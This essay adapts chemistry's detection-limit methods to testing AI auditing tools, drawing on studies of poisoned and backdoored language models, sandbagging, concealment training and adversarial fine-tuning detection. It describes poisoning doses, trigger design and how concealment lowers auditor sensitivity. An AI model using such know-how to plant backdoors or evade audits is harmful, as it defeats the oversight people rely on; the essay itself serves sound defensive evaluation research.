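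Currie warns that the most serious pitfall is giving too little attention to the size and variability of the blank for the whole procedure. Pure solvent put straight into an instrument gives a steadier reading than a blank that has gone through every step of sample preparation, so it makes the detection limit look lower than it is. Using an untouched base model as the blank may do the same for an auditing tool that is meant to examine fine-tuned models.

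Currie points out that successive readings from an instrument measure only its repeatability, because they leave out the variation from preparing each sample separately. Running an auditing agent 100 times on one model organism is like reading one vial 100 times. To learn how the tool performs on planted signals of that strength in general, researchers have to train several models, ideally from more than one base model, much as a manufacturer uses more than one instrument and batch of reagents.

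In chemistry, the matrix is everything in a sample other than the analyte, and a matrix effect is a change in the reading that the matrix causes. The same amount of a drug may be easy to find in water and hard to find in blood. For this reason the COVID-19 study diluted its virus in material from real nose swabs that had tested negative. Base models may also cause matrix effects. There is a hint of this in the rebuilt version of the Marks auditing game, where a technique that sometimes worked on the original model almost never worked on the rebuilt one. The difference would count as a matrix effect only if both models had learned the objective equally strongly. A cautious researcher would measure a separate limit of detection for each base model.

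Very high doses of analyte can also give misleadingly low readings. Some immunoassays use two antibodies, one fixed to a surface and one carrying a label, and the analyte produces a signal by joining them. If there is far too much analyte, each antibody binds a different molecule and few pairs form, so the signal drops. This is called the hook effect, after the shape of the dose-response curve. Limits of detection do not account for it because they describe only the low end of the scale. CLSI's *Evaluation of Detection Capability Implementation Guide* notes that every procedure also has an upper limit of quantitation, which EP17 does not cover.

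An auditing tool that works by comparison could have a hook effect. Suppose a tool takes the rate of a behaviour with a suspected trigger and subtracts the rate without it. A backdoor that fires in 90% of triggered responses and 2% of others would score 0.88. If heavier poisoning made the behaviour leak into ordinary conversation, the rates might be 95% and 80%, and the score would drop to 0.15. A strength series should therefore include at least one very strong plant. A laboratory that suspects a hook effect can dilute the sample and measure it again, but an auditor with a single suspect model has no equally simple way to weaken the signal.

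### Where the analogy is weaker

Chemists can buy certified reference materials, which are samples whose documented content is traceable to national or international standards. Language models have no equivalent, such as a model with a certified expression rate of 5%. Research groups can partly make up for this by sharing model organisms along with the prompts and grading rules they used to measure them. Currie also describes standard test data, which are simulated instrument signals with known content that chemists can use to check their data analysis separately from the rest of the assay. A fixed set of transcripts with a known number of planted incidents would serve the same purpose for an auditing agent. Such a set could have shown that the agent in Treutlein and colleagues' audit was losing evidence in its summaries.

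Reference samples also work best when the analyst doesn't recognise them. Currie observes that analysts often recognise supposedly blind samples by their appearance or timing, and may then take extra care. An agent told to expect a planted behaviour has the same advantage.

The lack of a common unit is a more serious problem. A milligram is the same amount in every laboratory, but an expression rate depends on the prompts and on who or what grades the answers. The same model might show a habit in 10% of its responses to one set of prompts and 2% to another. But biologists manage with units of this kind. The plaque-forming unit, used in the COVID-19 study, is defined by a procedure in which a technician spreads virus on a layer of cells and counts the holes that appear. Such a unit is usable as long as everyone follows the same procedure. For expression rates, researchers could fix the prompts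 and the grader for each planted behaviour.

Even a fixed procedure wouldn't make detection limits comparable across behaviours. A model that recommends risotto in 2% of its answers is harmless, while one that sabotages 2% of the code it writes is not. Currie discusses a similar problem with an imaginary monitor that predicts earthquakes from the radon they release beforehand. To judge whether the monitor is sensitive enough, society has to decide how large an undetected earthquake it can accept, and scientists have to convert that magnitude into an amount of radon. An auditor likewise needs to know what expression rate would be dangerous for a given behaviour before judging whether a limit of detection is low enough.

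The hardest difference to overcome between chemical testing and AI auditing is that a language model processes the auditor's questions and may answer differently because of them. Glucose reacts the same way whether or not anyone is testing for it. Someone who plants a backdoor may also design it to escape a particular tool. Chemistry has a partial precedent in the search for explosives, which people do hide, although the explosive itself does not respond to the detector. NIST describes a standard test for trace explosive detectors whose limit, LOD90, is the smallest amount that a single measurement has at least a 90% chance of detecting, with 90% confidence in that figure. A realistic blank must also have at least a 90% chance of passing without an alarm.

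Researchers can measure the effect of concealment by comparing the detection curve for plants with training against confession to the curve for plants without this training. If the detection limit is an expression rate of 5% without this training and 30% with it, the difference shows how much concealment reduces the tool's sensitivity. The result holds only for the kinds of concealment the researchers tried, and an attacker who has a copy of the tool can keep trying others until one works.

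## Choosing what to vary and checking what the model took up

Researchers who add 100 poisoned examples to a training set don't know how often the finished model will show the planted behaviour, whereas a chemist who dissolves five milligrams of a drug in a litre of water knows the sample's concentration. The 100 examples are the administered strength. The delivered strength is what the model took up, which researchers can learn only by measuring the trained model, usually as an expression rate.

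What a tester plants and what the model takes up can differ widely. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an early collection of backdoored language models, includes copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained to slant the sentiment of their answers when a trigger appeared. The copies had the same training settings but different triggers. The copy whose trigger was an invented word slanted 65% of its answers to triggered prompts, while the copy whose trigger was a phrase naming the current year slanted only 5%. If a detector flags the first copy and misses the second, it may be because the second has hardly any backdoor to find, not because its trigger is harder to detect.

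Plotting detection against administered strength can also give a detection limit that doesn't hold for any of the models tested. Suppose a researcher trains ten models on the same number of poisoned examples, and the backdoor ends up with an expression rate of 90% in five of them and 5% in the other five. If a tool finds 95% of the strong plants and 5% of the weak ones, it finds half of the ten on average. The researcher would conclude that this dose is the tool's LoD50, although the tool doesn't have a 50% chance of finding the backdoor in any of the ten models. Plotting the same results against delivered strength gives one point at 95% detection and another at 5%, which makes it obvious that no models of intermediate strength were tested.

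Administered strength is still the better axis for someone who guards training data and wants to know how many bad documents could get through before an audit would catch the result. Delivered strength also has a weakness, because it is an outcome of training that the experimenter does not set. The models that took up the behaviour most strongly may have changed in other ways too, and a tool may be reacting to those changes. Both numbers are therefore worth recording for every model, though the detection curve should use delivered strength.

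### Poisoned examples: count, share and saturation

The poisoned share of the training data can be a poor guide to what the model takes up, although researchers often report it. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. They repeated each combination with three random seeds. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though 250 documents were a far smaller share of the largest model's training text than of the smallest's.

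Holding the poisoned share of the training data constant at the smallest model's 0.0035% would have meant using 250 documents for that model and about 5,400 for the largest. The two models would seem to have had the same dose, but the larger one would have had more than 20 times as many documents as it needed. Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

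To measure the effect, they gave each finished model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity is low for text that a language model predicts well and high for random tokens, so it rises sharply when a model starts to write gibberish. They counted an average rise of more than 50 as a success, and the models with 250 or 500 documents ended above 200. This is good evidence that the backdoor worked, but it doesn't give an expression rate, because the same average rise could come from mild disorder in every response or complete gibberish in some. To place these models on a detection curve, a researcher would need to count the gibberish responses.

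The count isn't a complete measure of dose either. Models needed more poisoned examples when many of them arrived in the same batch, which is the group of examples a model processes before each update of its weights. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. Three backdoors that worked almost every time just after poisoning faded at different speeds when training continued on clean text. The backdoors from early training also did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so an auditor who receives the finished assistant has nothing to find, even though the administered strength is unchanged. The expression rate therefore has to be measured on the exact version of the model that the tool will examine.

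At the other end of the scale, adding more poisoned examples may have almost no effect. Li and colleagues also trained models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared, which they call jailbreaking, using between 100 and 400 poisoned examples. Over that range, the success rate with one trigger rose from 82.7% to 87.9%. This increase is hardly larger than its standard error, which is about 4.6 percentage points if each rate comes from the 120 test prompts that the paper describes. With two other triggers, the rate rose by about 8 and 9 points.

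The 87.9% figure matches the paper's result for the Llama model with 7 billion parameters, which complied with 26% of triggered requests before any poisoning. If this is the same model, about nine-tenths of the total increase came from the first 100 examples. A detector tested at these four doses would probably do about equally well at each, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that its performance doesn't depend on signal strength. The informative models would be those trained on fewer than 100 examples or, in Souly and colleagues' experiments, on between 100 and 250 documents.

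### Trigger salience

Trigger salience has no natural unit, but three measurable quantities can stand in for it. One is how rare the trigger is as text. If a reference language model gives the trigger $t$ a probability $p(t)$ in an ordinary context, its rarity in bits is $-\log_2 p(t)$, so a phrase with a probability of one in a million scores about 20. Length alone raises the score, so it helps to report the score per token too.

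Another is how often the trigger occurs in ordinary use, which a researcher can count in a large sample of real prompts. This works for topics as well as exact phrases. For example, the model from Szablewski and colleagues that favours Italian food has no secret phrase, but a researcher can easily count how many prompts are about food.

The frequency of the trigger largely determines what an auditor will see without knowing it. If a share $f$ of ordinary prompts contains the trigger, the expression rate is $s$, and the model shows the behaviour in a share $c$ of responses to other prompts, then the rate in ordinary use is

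$$R = f s + (1-f)\,c$$

Suppose $c$ is zero. A backdoor with an expression rate of 90% and a trigger that occurs in one prompt per million has about one chance in 1,100 of appearing at least once in 1,000 ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 50 was about food, a food preference with an expression rate of 50% would appear about ten times in the same 1,000 prompts. The backdoor is the stronger signal by expression rate alone, but an auditor who samples ordinary conversations is far more likely to see the food preference.

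The third quantity is how many different inputs activate the behaviour. Researchers can estimate it by testing misspellings, paraphrases and strings that resemble the trigger, because a model may learn a broader trigger than the one in its training data. Souly and colleagues found that some poisoned models also reacted to strings similar to the trigger, but behaved normally when the prompt contained nothing like it. Further clean training quickly removed most of the reactions to similar strings, while the backdoor itself faded slowly. A backdoor can therefore become harder to find by chance as clean training continues.

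Varying salience alone is difficult because a new trigger usually changes uptake too. Li and colleagues suspect that the year phrase worked badly because numbers have little distinctive meaning for a model to associate with a behaviour. But in another task, the same phrase made the 7-billion-parameter Llama model refuse requests 55% of the time, and a 13-billion-parameter model 93% of the time. Uptake depends on the combination of trigger, behaviour and base model. To test whether less salient triggers are harder to detect, a researcher has to adjust the training for each trigger until the expression rates match.

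### Objective strength

Researchers can strengthen a planted objective with more demonstrations, longer training or a higher learning rate (the size of each update to the weights). Wang and colleagues describe a dial that needs only one training run. They take a weighted average of the original model's weights $W_0$ and the trained model's weights $W_1$:

$$W_q = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_1, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1$$

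Setting $q$ to 0 gives the original model and setting it to 1 gives the full model organism. Wang and colleagues adjust $q$ to reduce the damage training does to a model's other abilities, but adjusting it would also produce a graded series with little compute. The expression rate may not rise in proportion to $q$, so it needs to be measured at each setting. A series from one training run also has no variation between runs, and a tool that works on one member by accident may work on the others for the same reason.

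The most basic measure of objective strength is the expression rate. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses 200 queries that should bring out the behaviour. A judge model (a language model that grades responses) answers six yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether a normally trained assistant would have given the same answer. The judging costs about $3.70 per model.

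That question matters because some behaviours are common before anyone plants them. In Li and colleagues' jailbreaking tests, a poisoned Mistral model and a poisoned Llama model with 13 billion parameters each complied with about 90% of triggered requests. But Mistral had complied with 83% before poisoning and Llama with only 16%. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, correct for this by dividing the increase by the largest increase possible. With $r_0$ as the rate before training and $r_1$ as the rate after it, the corrected shift is

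$$\Delta = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{1 - r_0}$$

This gives 0.39 for Mistral and 0.89 for Llama. The correction can exaggerate small changes when the starting rate is high, so the raw rates should be reported with it.

An objective can also be narrow or broad. Domingues and colleagues study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). They excluded test prompts on the subject of the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, to check that the test prompts were not themselves causing the bad behaviour.

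Most earlier studies reduce misalignment to a single rate, often from eight open-ended questions. Domingues and colleagues found that this rate tracked the average size of the change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Two models with the same rate typically scored 0.28 apart on the behaviour where they differed most, compared with 0.07 when the same model was measured twice. Models trained on insecure code had a rate of zero on the eight questions even though their discrimination score had risen by 0.18 on average, so anyone using the rate to measure strength would have classed them as blanks.

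Severity is harder to score than frequency. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the actions of AI agents on a ladder and compares three judge models with a reference score. Each judge gave the exact level in more than 85% of cases, with an average error of less than 0.4 of a level. But all three rated every level 6 case as level 4. They detected the worst single action but missed that a later step had escalated it. They also sometimes misclassified a harmless external action as an attack. A severity scale with these errors would group the most dangerous model organisms with moderately dangerous ones, despite the good overall agreement.

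Varying one of rate, breadth and severity while holding the other two as steady as possible is a cleaner design than multiplying all three into one strength score. With a combined score, a model that sabotages 2% of its code and one that flatters 40% of its users could score the same, although a tool might easily find one and miss the other.

### Injecting a signal of known size

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty of training by adding a signal directly to a model's activations while it runs. If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer and $v$ is a vector that represents some concept, the altered activations are

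$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The experimenter can choose the strength $\alpha$ exactly and change it without retraining. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives an otherwise identical blank.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) used this method to test whether models can notice changes in their own activations. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations just before a model answered a request to talk about dust, then subtracted the average for other words. After telling the model that someone might inject a thought into its activations, Lindsey injected the vector and asked whether the model had noticed anything. The model's own report is the detection tool here. A trial succeeded only if the model said that it noticed a thought and identified the concept, and did so before mentioning the word for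 any other reason.

Lindsey tried 50 concepts at a range of layers and compared injection strengths. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network with a strength of 2 or 4, where it succeeded in only about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. At low strengths it usually reported nothing. At high strengths it talked about the concept instead of reporting an injected thought. When "dust" was injected, for example, it remarked on a faint speck of dust. At still higher strengths the output was often garbled. The detection curve therefore rises and then falls, as in the hook effect in immunoassays, so testing only at high strengths could have missed the ability.

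The effect of a given injection strength varied by concept and layer. The model missed some concepts at strengths where it noticed others, and it was best at noticing abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It noticed no vectors in random directions until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length it noticed 9 in 100. In another experiment, Lindsey used injection to make a model accept as its own a word that someone else had written into its answer, and this worked best at an earlier layer.

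Administered and delivered strength can thus differ even when the experimenter sets the dose exactly. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, argues that comparing vectors of equal length is unfair, because a random direction usually disturbs the model's computation less than a meaningful one. Later layers can also partly compensate for a change in an earlier one. Ferrara proposes measuring how much each injection shifts the model's next-token predictions, then adjusting the random vectors until they cause the same shift. This is hard in practice. Ferrara matched the shifts for one model, overshot for a second and used random vectors of a fixed length for the rest.

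Ferrara altered the activations of eight openly available models and asked them whether anything had changed, and none did better than chance. In the two models with carefully calibrated doses, however, a linear probe on the same activations detected the change with 75% and 96% accuracy. A model trained specifically to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. The probe showed that the signal was present, and the trained model showed that the test could register a correct report, so the failure lay in the models' ability to report the change. A negative result is much more convincing with both checks, but few tests of auditing tools include them.

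Injection is a poor imitation of a planted behaviour. It leaves the weights unchanged, so a tool that examines weights has nothing to find. The model has not been trained to link a trigger to a response or to conceal anything. A single concept injected into one layer is also far simpler than an objective that affects many kinds of conversation. Lindsey acknowledges that injection puts a model in a state unlike any it enters in training or normal use. The method is most useful for calibrating tools that read activations, much as chemists use simulated instrument signals. A detection limit in units of $\alpha$ is little help in predicting the expression rate at which the same tool would find a trained behaviour.

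### Checks before running a tool

Researchers should measure the expression rate on prompts that the model did not see in training, since a model may repeat memorised answers without having learned the habit behind them. For each behaviour, Szablewski and colleagues set aside two groups of prompts, using one while adjusting the training and the other only for the final measurement. The second group is necessary because a researcher who tries many training runs and keeps the one closest to a target rate selects partly for luck, so the chosen model's rate will tend to be further from the target on new prompts.

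A second set of prompts, without the trigger, measures how often the behaviour leaks. The poisoned Mistral model complied with 90% of harmful requests with the trigger and 58% without it, so the trigger added only 32 percentage points. Leakage in Szablewski and colleagues' trained models was far lower, averaging 0.14% and reaching at most 1.0%, compared with 0.02% in models with no planted habit. Even leakage this low can matter when the trigger is rare. At 0.14%, the behaviour would leak once or twice in 1,000 ordinary prompts. A trigger that occurs once in a million prompts would produce almost no instances in the same sample, so an auditor who caught such a model might have detected only the leak.

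The judge model needs a test of its own, on responses that people have already labelled. Suppose it recognises a share $t$ of the responses that show the behaviour and wrongly flags a share $u$ of those that don't. If the true expression rate is $s$, the judge will report a rate of

$$o = t s + u(1-s) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{o-u}{t-u}$$

With $t$ at 90% and $u$ at 3%, a model with a true rate of 50% appears to have a rate of 46.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. But a true rate of 2% appears as 4.7%, and a clean model appears to show the behaviour 3% of the time. So judge errors distort the axis most at the weak end, where the detection limit of a good tool is likely to be. The formula corrects the average error if $t$ and $u$ are the same for the models in the test as for the labelled responses. Domingues and colleagues also use two judges from different model families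 and test whether their ranking of models holds under 15 combinations of cut-off scores.

Two models with the same expression rate may differ in how much the training damaged them. Wang and colleagues compared two models with false beliefs about baking cakes that each showed the behaviour about 71% of the time. In ordinary conversation, one answered normally and the other kept repeating itself. An auditor could easily flag the second model for its repetition without discovering its false beliefs. Comparing each model's scores on standard tests of general knowledge and chat quality with the base model's scores would expose this kind of difference.

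The last step is to match strength across the models being compared. Szablewski and colleagues chose one model in each family as the reference, then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data for the others until their expression rates matched the reference's. On the final prompts, all but one group of models came within 6 percentage points of the reference. Matching rules out expression rate as the main explanation for a difference in detection, but not other explanations. These matched models still varied greatly in how easily tools found the habit.

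A tolerance of 6 points is reasonable when the target rate is 70%, but at a target of 5% it would accept anything from a clean model to one with twice the intended strength. Weak plants therefore need a tolerance set as a proportion of the target. They also need more prompts. If a model shows the behaviour in 10 of 200 responses, its true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. Narrowing that range to 4% to 6% takes roughly 1,800 responses, which would cost about $34 per model at the judging price in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*.

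## Using clean models to set the threshold

A 60% detection rate is impressive if the tool flags only 1% of clean models, but a tool that also flags 60% of clean models is no better than chance. Researchers therefore need to set the threshold using clean models before they measure detection rates, just as chemists use blank samples to set the limit of blank.

A clean model is harder to define than a chemist's blank. Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways besides planting a behaviour, and a tool can react to any of these changes. If the clean models lack these other changes, the threshold can end up too low, making the tool look more sensitive than it is.

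### Blanks of rising difficulty

The easiest blank to use is the untouched base model, which exposes false alarms caused by the model's existing habits or by the grader's mistakes. Szablewski and colleagues gave prompts on military subjects to two untouched models, which brought up submarines in 15% and 21% of their responses. An auditor who flags any model that brings up submarines in at least three of 20 answers would flag these two about 60% and 81% of the time. The same rule would work well for Italian food, which the untouched models favoured in only 3% of responses.

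*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses an untouched model, Qwen3-14B, to decide which models with planted behaviours are worth testing. An AuditBench model qualified only if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to trigger prompts, and if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the untouched model was above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of 13 models qualified. If a tool had missed the behaviours in the other six, it would have been hard to tell whether the tool had failed or the behaviours had been planted too weakly.

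Some tools can hardly raise a false alarm on an untouched model. Model diffing, for example, would compare the base model with itself and find no difference. A fairer blank for such tools is a benign fine-tune, a model trained further on ordinary, harmless data. Testing on it shows whether a tool is reacting to fine-tuning in general instead of the planted behaviour. It also shows whether the tool raises alarms over side effects, since even harmless training data can make a model a little more willing to answer dangerous requests.

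The test itself can also raise a clean model's score. Taylor and colleagues had auditors fine-tune each suspect model on a single correct answer to a task, expecting its score to jump if it had been hiding its ability (sandbagging). But a benign fine-tuned model gained 10 percentage points on a test of difficult science questions, and the auditors still believed it was sandbagging. An untouched reference model also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. After training, most models scored almost perfectly at noughts and crosses, whether or not they had been sandbagging. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. A gain of 10 points is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, and each task needs its own threshold.

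The hardest blank is a matched fine-tune, trained on the same topic in the same way but without the planted behaviour. For the model that favours Italian food, the blank would be trained on just as many conversations about food, but with dishes from all over the world. A tool that reports only that the training data concerned food would flag both models. Domingues and colleagues trained control models of this kind, using the same prompts with good answers.

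If an audit adds a training step, the clean model should go through that step too. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained a student model to imitate a suspect model, then asked the student about hidden behaviour. To check that this procedure doesn't create false confessions, they repeated it with a clean model in place of the suspect and compared the student's answers with each of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench. For 12 behaviours, at most 1.5% of the answers counted as confessions. For the other two, seeking users' emotional attachment and self-promotion, the rate was 16.5%.

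The student had already given such answers 9% and 6.5% of the time before any training, so the procedure does not account for all of that 16.5%. When pressed to name a goal, it often made one up about keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer. Some of the remaining increase may be luck, because each figure is the highest from 35 versions saved during training. The comparison is still fair, because Prasanna and colleagues also picked the highest figure for the models with real planted behaviours. Students of models that really had these two behaviours reported them in 100% and 97% of answers. A threshold of 20% would separate those models from the clean one, and 2% would be enough for the other 12 behaviours.

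### How far the threshold moves the result

AI companies let customers fine-tune their models, and some customers may do this to remove a model's safeguards. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an agent that checks a fine-tuned model before release. The agent can read the training data and question the model before and after fine-tuning. It ends each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10.

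They tested it on eight adversarial fine-tunes, and had confirmed that each would answer harmful requests when prompted in the right way. One had learned to answer such requests in a cipher, another contained a backdoor, and a third was trained on a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were adversarial. The five benign fine-tunes included models trained on text in Kashmiri, on questions about proteins and disease, and on insecure code written for teaching. The last is close to a matched blank, because one of the adversarial models was trained on insecure code without the educational purpose.

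For each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones. The table shows the share of adversarial audits at or above a threshold that allows false alarms in 0%, 1% or 5% of benign audits. The "standard benchmark" is a fixed set of 330 harmful requests. The "adapted benchmark" lets the agent rewrite those requests to include a suspected trigger or cipher.

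| Tools available to the agent | 0% false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions, data | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Questions, data, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Questions, data, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Questions, data, summaries of all the data | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
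| Questions, data, adapted benchmark, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, and running Python code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With questions, data and the standard benchmark, the detection rate rises from 1.9% to 35.6% to 58.8% as the allowed false positive rate increases. Because there were 100 benign audits, raising the allowed rate from 0% to 1% means accepting one false alarm, and this increases the number of detections from 3 to 57.

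The threshold also changes which tools look best. The adapted benchmark with questions and data leads at 0%, while the full set of tools leads at 1%, with a detection rate of 56.2%. At 5%, four sets of tools are within 3 points of each other, although their rates at 1% range from 4.2% to 56.2%. A common summary over all thresholds, the AUROC, can rank tools differently than a single threshold does. The AUROC is the chance that a random adversarial audit scores higher than a random benign one. It is 0.849 for training data alone and 0.811 for the full set, even though the full set detects more than twice as much at 1%.

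Which column to use depends on how rare real attacks are. If 100 out of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs were adversarial, the full set of tools would catch about 56 of them at the 1% threshold and raise about 1,000 false alarms. At the 5% threshold, it would catch about 60 but raise about 5,000 false alarms, each of which might hold up a legitimate customer.

Egler and colleagues think some of the false alarms were partly justified. The Kashmiri model sometimes complied with harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful or coherent. The agent also gave the protein model high scores because it thought the training data was false medical information, which looks more like a mistake. Agents with better tools for questioning the models found more of these borderline faults. Testers need to decide in advance whether a model with accidentally weakened safeguards counts as clean. Otherwise,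 a better tool may get a worse false positive rate because it detected a real fault.

A single odd audit matters less when several audits are pooled. In another experiment, a second agent read ten audits of the same model, investigated further and gave its own score. When auditing was limited to asking the model questions and reading its training data, this raised the detection rate from 5.6% to 49.4% at a 0% false alarm rate.

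### How many clean models are enough

A tool that raises no alarms on 30 clean models may still have a false positive rate of nearly 10%. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no alarms on $n$ independent models is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

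If a tool raises no alarms on n clean models, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 30 models the rule gives 10%, and the exact limit is 9.5%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 models without an alarm, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300. One alarm among those 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

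The same limit applies if the tester sets the threshold just above the highest of the 30 clean scores, even though this guarantees no alarms on those models. It no longer applies if the tester also uses those 30 models to choose between tools or prompts, because the winner will have scored best partly by luck. The tester can avoid this problem by choosing the tool and threshold on one group of clean models and measuring the false positive rate on another.

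Repeating audits on the same few models is a poor substitute for auditing more models. Egler and colleagues' 100 benign audits cover only five models. If one in four benign fine-tunes had a quirk that made the agent flag it nearly every time, a random sample of five would contain no such model 24% of the time. The tester would then see almost no false alarms, however often the agent repeated its audits. Even if the agent never flagged any of five models, the share of benign models it would flag could still be as high as 45%.

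Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information repeated measurements contain. With $m$ audits of each model, $n$ audits in total and a correlation of $\rho$ between the scores of two audits of the same model, the effective number of independent audits is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The effective sample size for 100 audits of five models is about 34 if $\rho$, the correlation between audits of the same model, is 0.1, and fewer than 10 if $\rho$ is 0.5. If every audit of a model gives the same result, it is 5. The same applies to the 160 audits of eight models on the adversarial side of the table.

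Repeating audits is tempting because an audit costs far less than fine-tuning another model. In Egler and colleagues' experiment, an audit with questions and training data cost about $1, while the average fine-tune cost $120, so 300 benign fine-tunes would cost $36,000.

Training more clean models on the same data improves the estimate of the false alarm rate less than it seems to. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tests a backdoor detector for classifiers on 48 clean models, built by training four architectures three times each on four datasets. The detector raised 12 false alarms, a rate of 25%. If the models are treated as independent, the 95% interval is about 15% to 39%. But false alarms were less common on datasets with many classes, so the rate on a new dataset could easily fall outside that range. Clean models should vary in whatever is likely to affect the tool's results, and testers should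 calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole datasets or models instead of single audits.

### Tools that return text or thousands of features

The grader that compares an auditing agent's report with the planted behaviour may be too lenient. It could accept a guess that the model is "too eager to please" whether the planted behaviour is flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, or seeking users' emotional attachment. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the collection can't be used to measure how often the judge model that Sheshadri and colleagues use would accept a lucky guess about a clean model.

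Allowing several guesses makes lucky matches more likely. If each of ten guesses independently has a chance $g$ of matching by luck, the chance that at least one matches is $1-(1-g)^{10}$. This is about 10% when $g$ is 1% and 26% when $g$ is 3%. To measure the real rate, researchers could run the agent on clean models and have the judge compare its ten guesses with each planted behaviour. Common faults such as flattery would probably match more often than a preference for Russia's interests, so each behaviour would get its own false positive rate.

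The agent also needs to be able to report that it found nothing, because an agent that must always name ten behaviours will be wrong about every clean model. Prasanna and colleagues let their auditor conclude that a model has no hidden behaviour. Even with this option, some apparent errors may be real discoveries. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the faults their base model already had, so an agent can report a genuine problem and get no credit for it. Running the agent on the untouched model would identify these problems.

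An easier way to estimate lucky matches is to grade a tool's output against the wrong behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues did this to find a noise floor, which is the score a tool can reach without detecting the behaviour. For activation oracles, they used the judge for the submarine habit to grade results for models with false beliefs about cakes or a taste for Italian food, and the Italian food judge to grade results for the submarine models. The floors were between 2.7% and 6.4% at one layer and zero at a later one. Nearly all the false matches came from one prompt, about a dystopian future of intelligent machines, which apparently made the oracle's descriptions sound military.

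This method needs no extra models, but it works only if the behaviours are clearly different. Szablewski and colleagues did not compare cakes with Italian food, because those behaviours had prompts in common. The method shows how often a judge accepts the wrong answer but, unlike a clean model, it does not show how often the tool would report something suspicious when there is nothing to find.

Noise floors can be imprecise when they are estimated from few scores. For sparse autoencoders, Szablewski and colleagues measured the share of active features whose descriptions related to the planted habit. They set each floor at the 95th percentile of a curve fitted to just seven wrong-behaviour scores. Some floors were above all seven scores, and others were below several of them. On the main measure, only one of 12 models cleared its floor, with a score of 0.062 against a floor of 0.057. If the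 floors were exactly right and the models independent, at least one of 12 would clear its floor by chance 46% of the time, so this result is very weak evidence that the tool detected anything.

An auditor who tests features one by one can get many more false positives. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested which of an autoencoder's 32,768 features were related to whether a film review was positive or negative. If none were, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still pick out about 1,640. Enkhbayar instead controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported features that are false positives.

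The method creates a fake partner, called a knockoff, for each feature. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the real features do, but they contain no extra information about the reviews. A classifier then learns to predict the sentiment from real and fake features together. Each feature gets a score $W_j$, which is the size of the classifier's coefficient for the real feature minus the size of its coefficient for the knockoff. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores is a good estimate of how many large positive scores are due to luck. The threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

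$$\frac{1+\#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

where $\#$ means "the number of features with" and $q$ is the target rate. Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features with a target of 10%, and 129 passed. About 13 of these could be expected to be false. The guarantee depends on knowing how the features are distributed, and Enkhbayar approximated this with a bell curve. That is a doubtful fit for features that are usually zero, such as the third-ranked one, which was active on only 5% of the reviews.

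The method Enkhbayar uses limits false discoveries but not misses, so a feature with a weak but real connection to sentiment could easily fail to pass. Enkhbayar's further conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations therefore doesn't follow.

In an audit, the classifier could predict whether a set of activations came from the suspect model or from a clean one. If the two models did not differ, every reported feature would be false, and controlling the false discovery rate at 10% would mean at most a 10% chance of reporting any. But a suspect model will differ from its base model in many harmless ways, and features that reflect these differences count statistically as true discoveries. Comparing the suspect with a matched fine-tune would remove many of these harmless differences.

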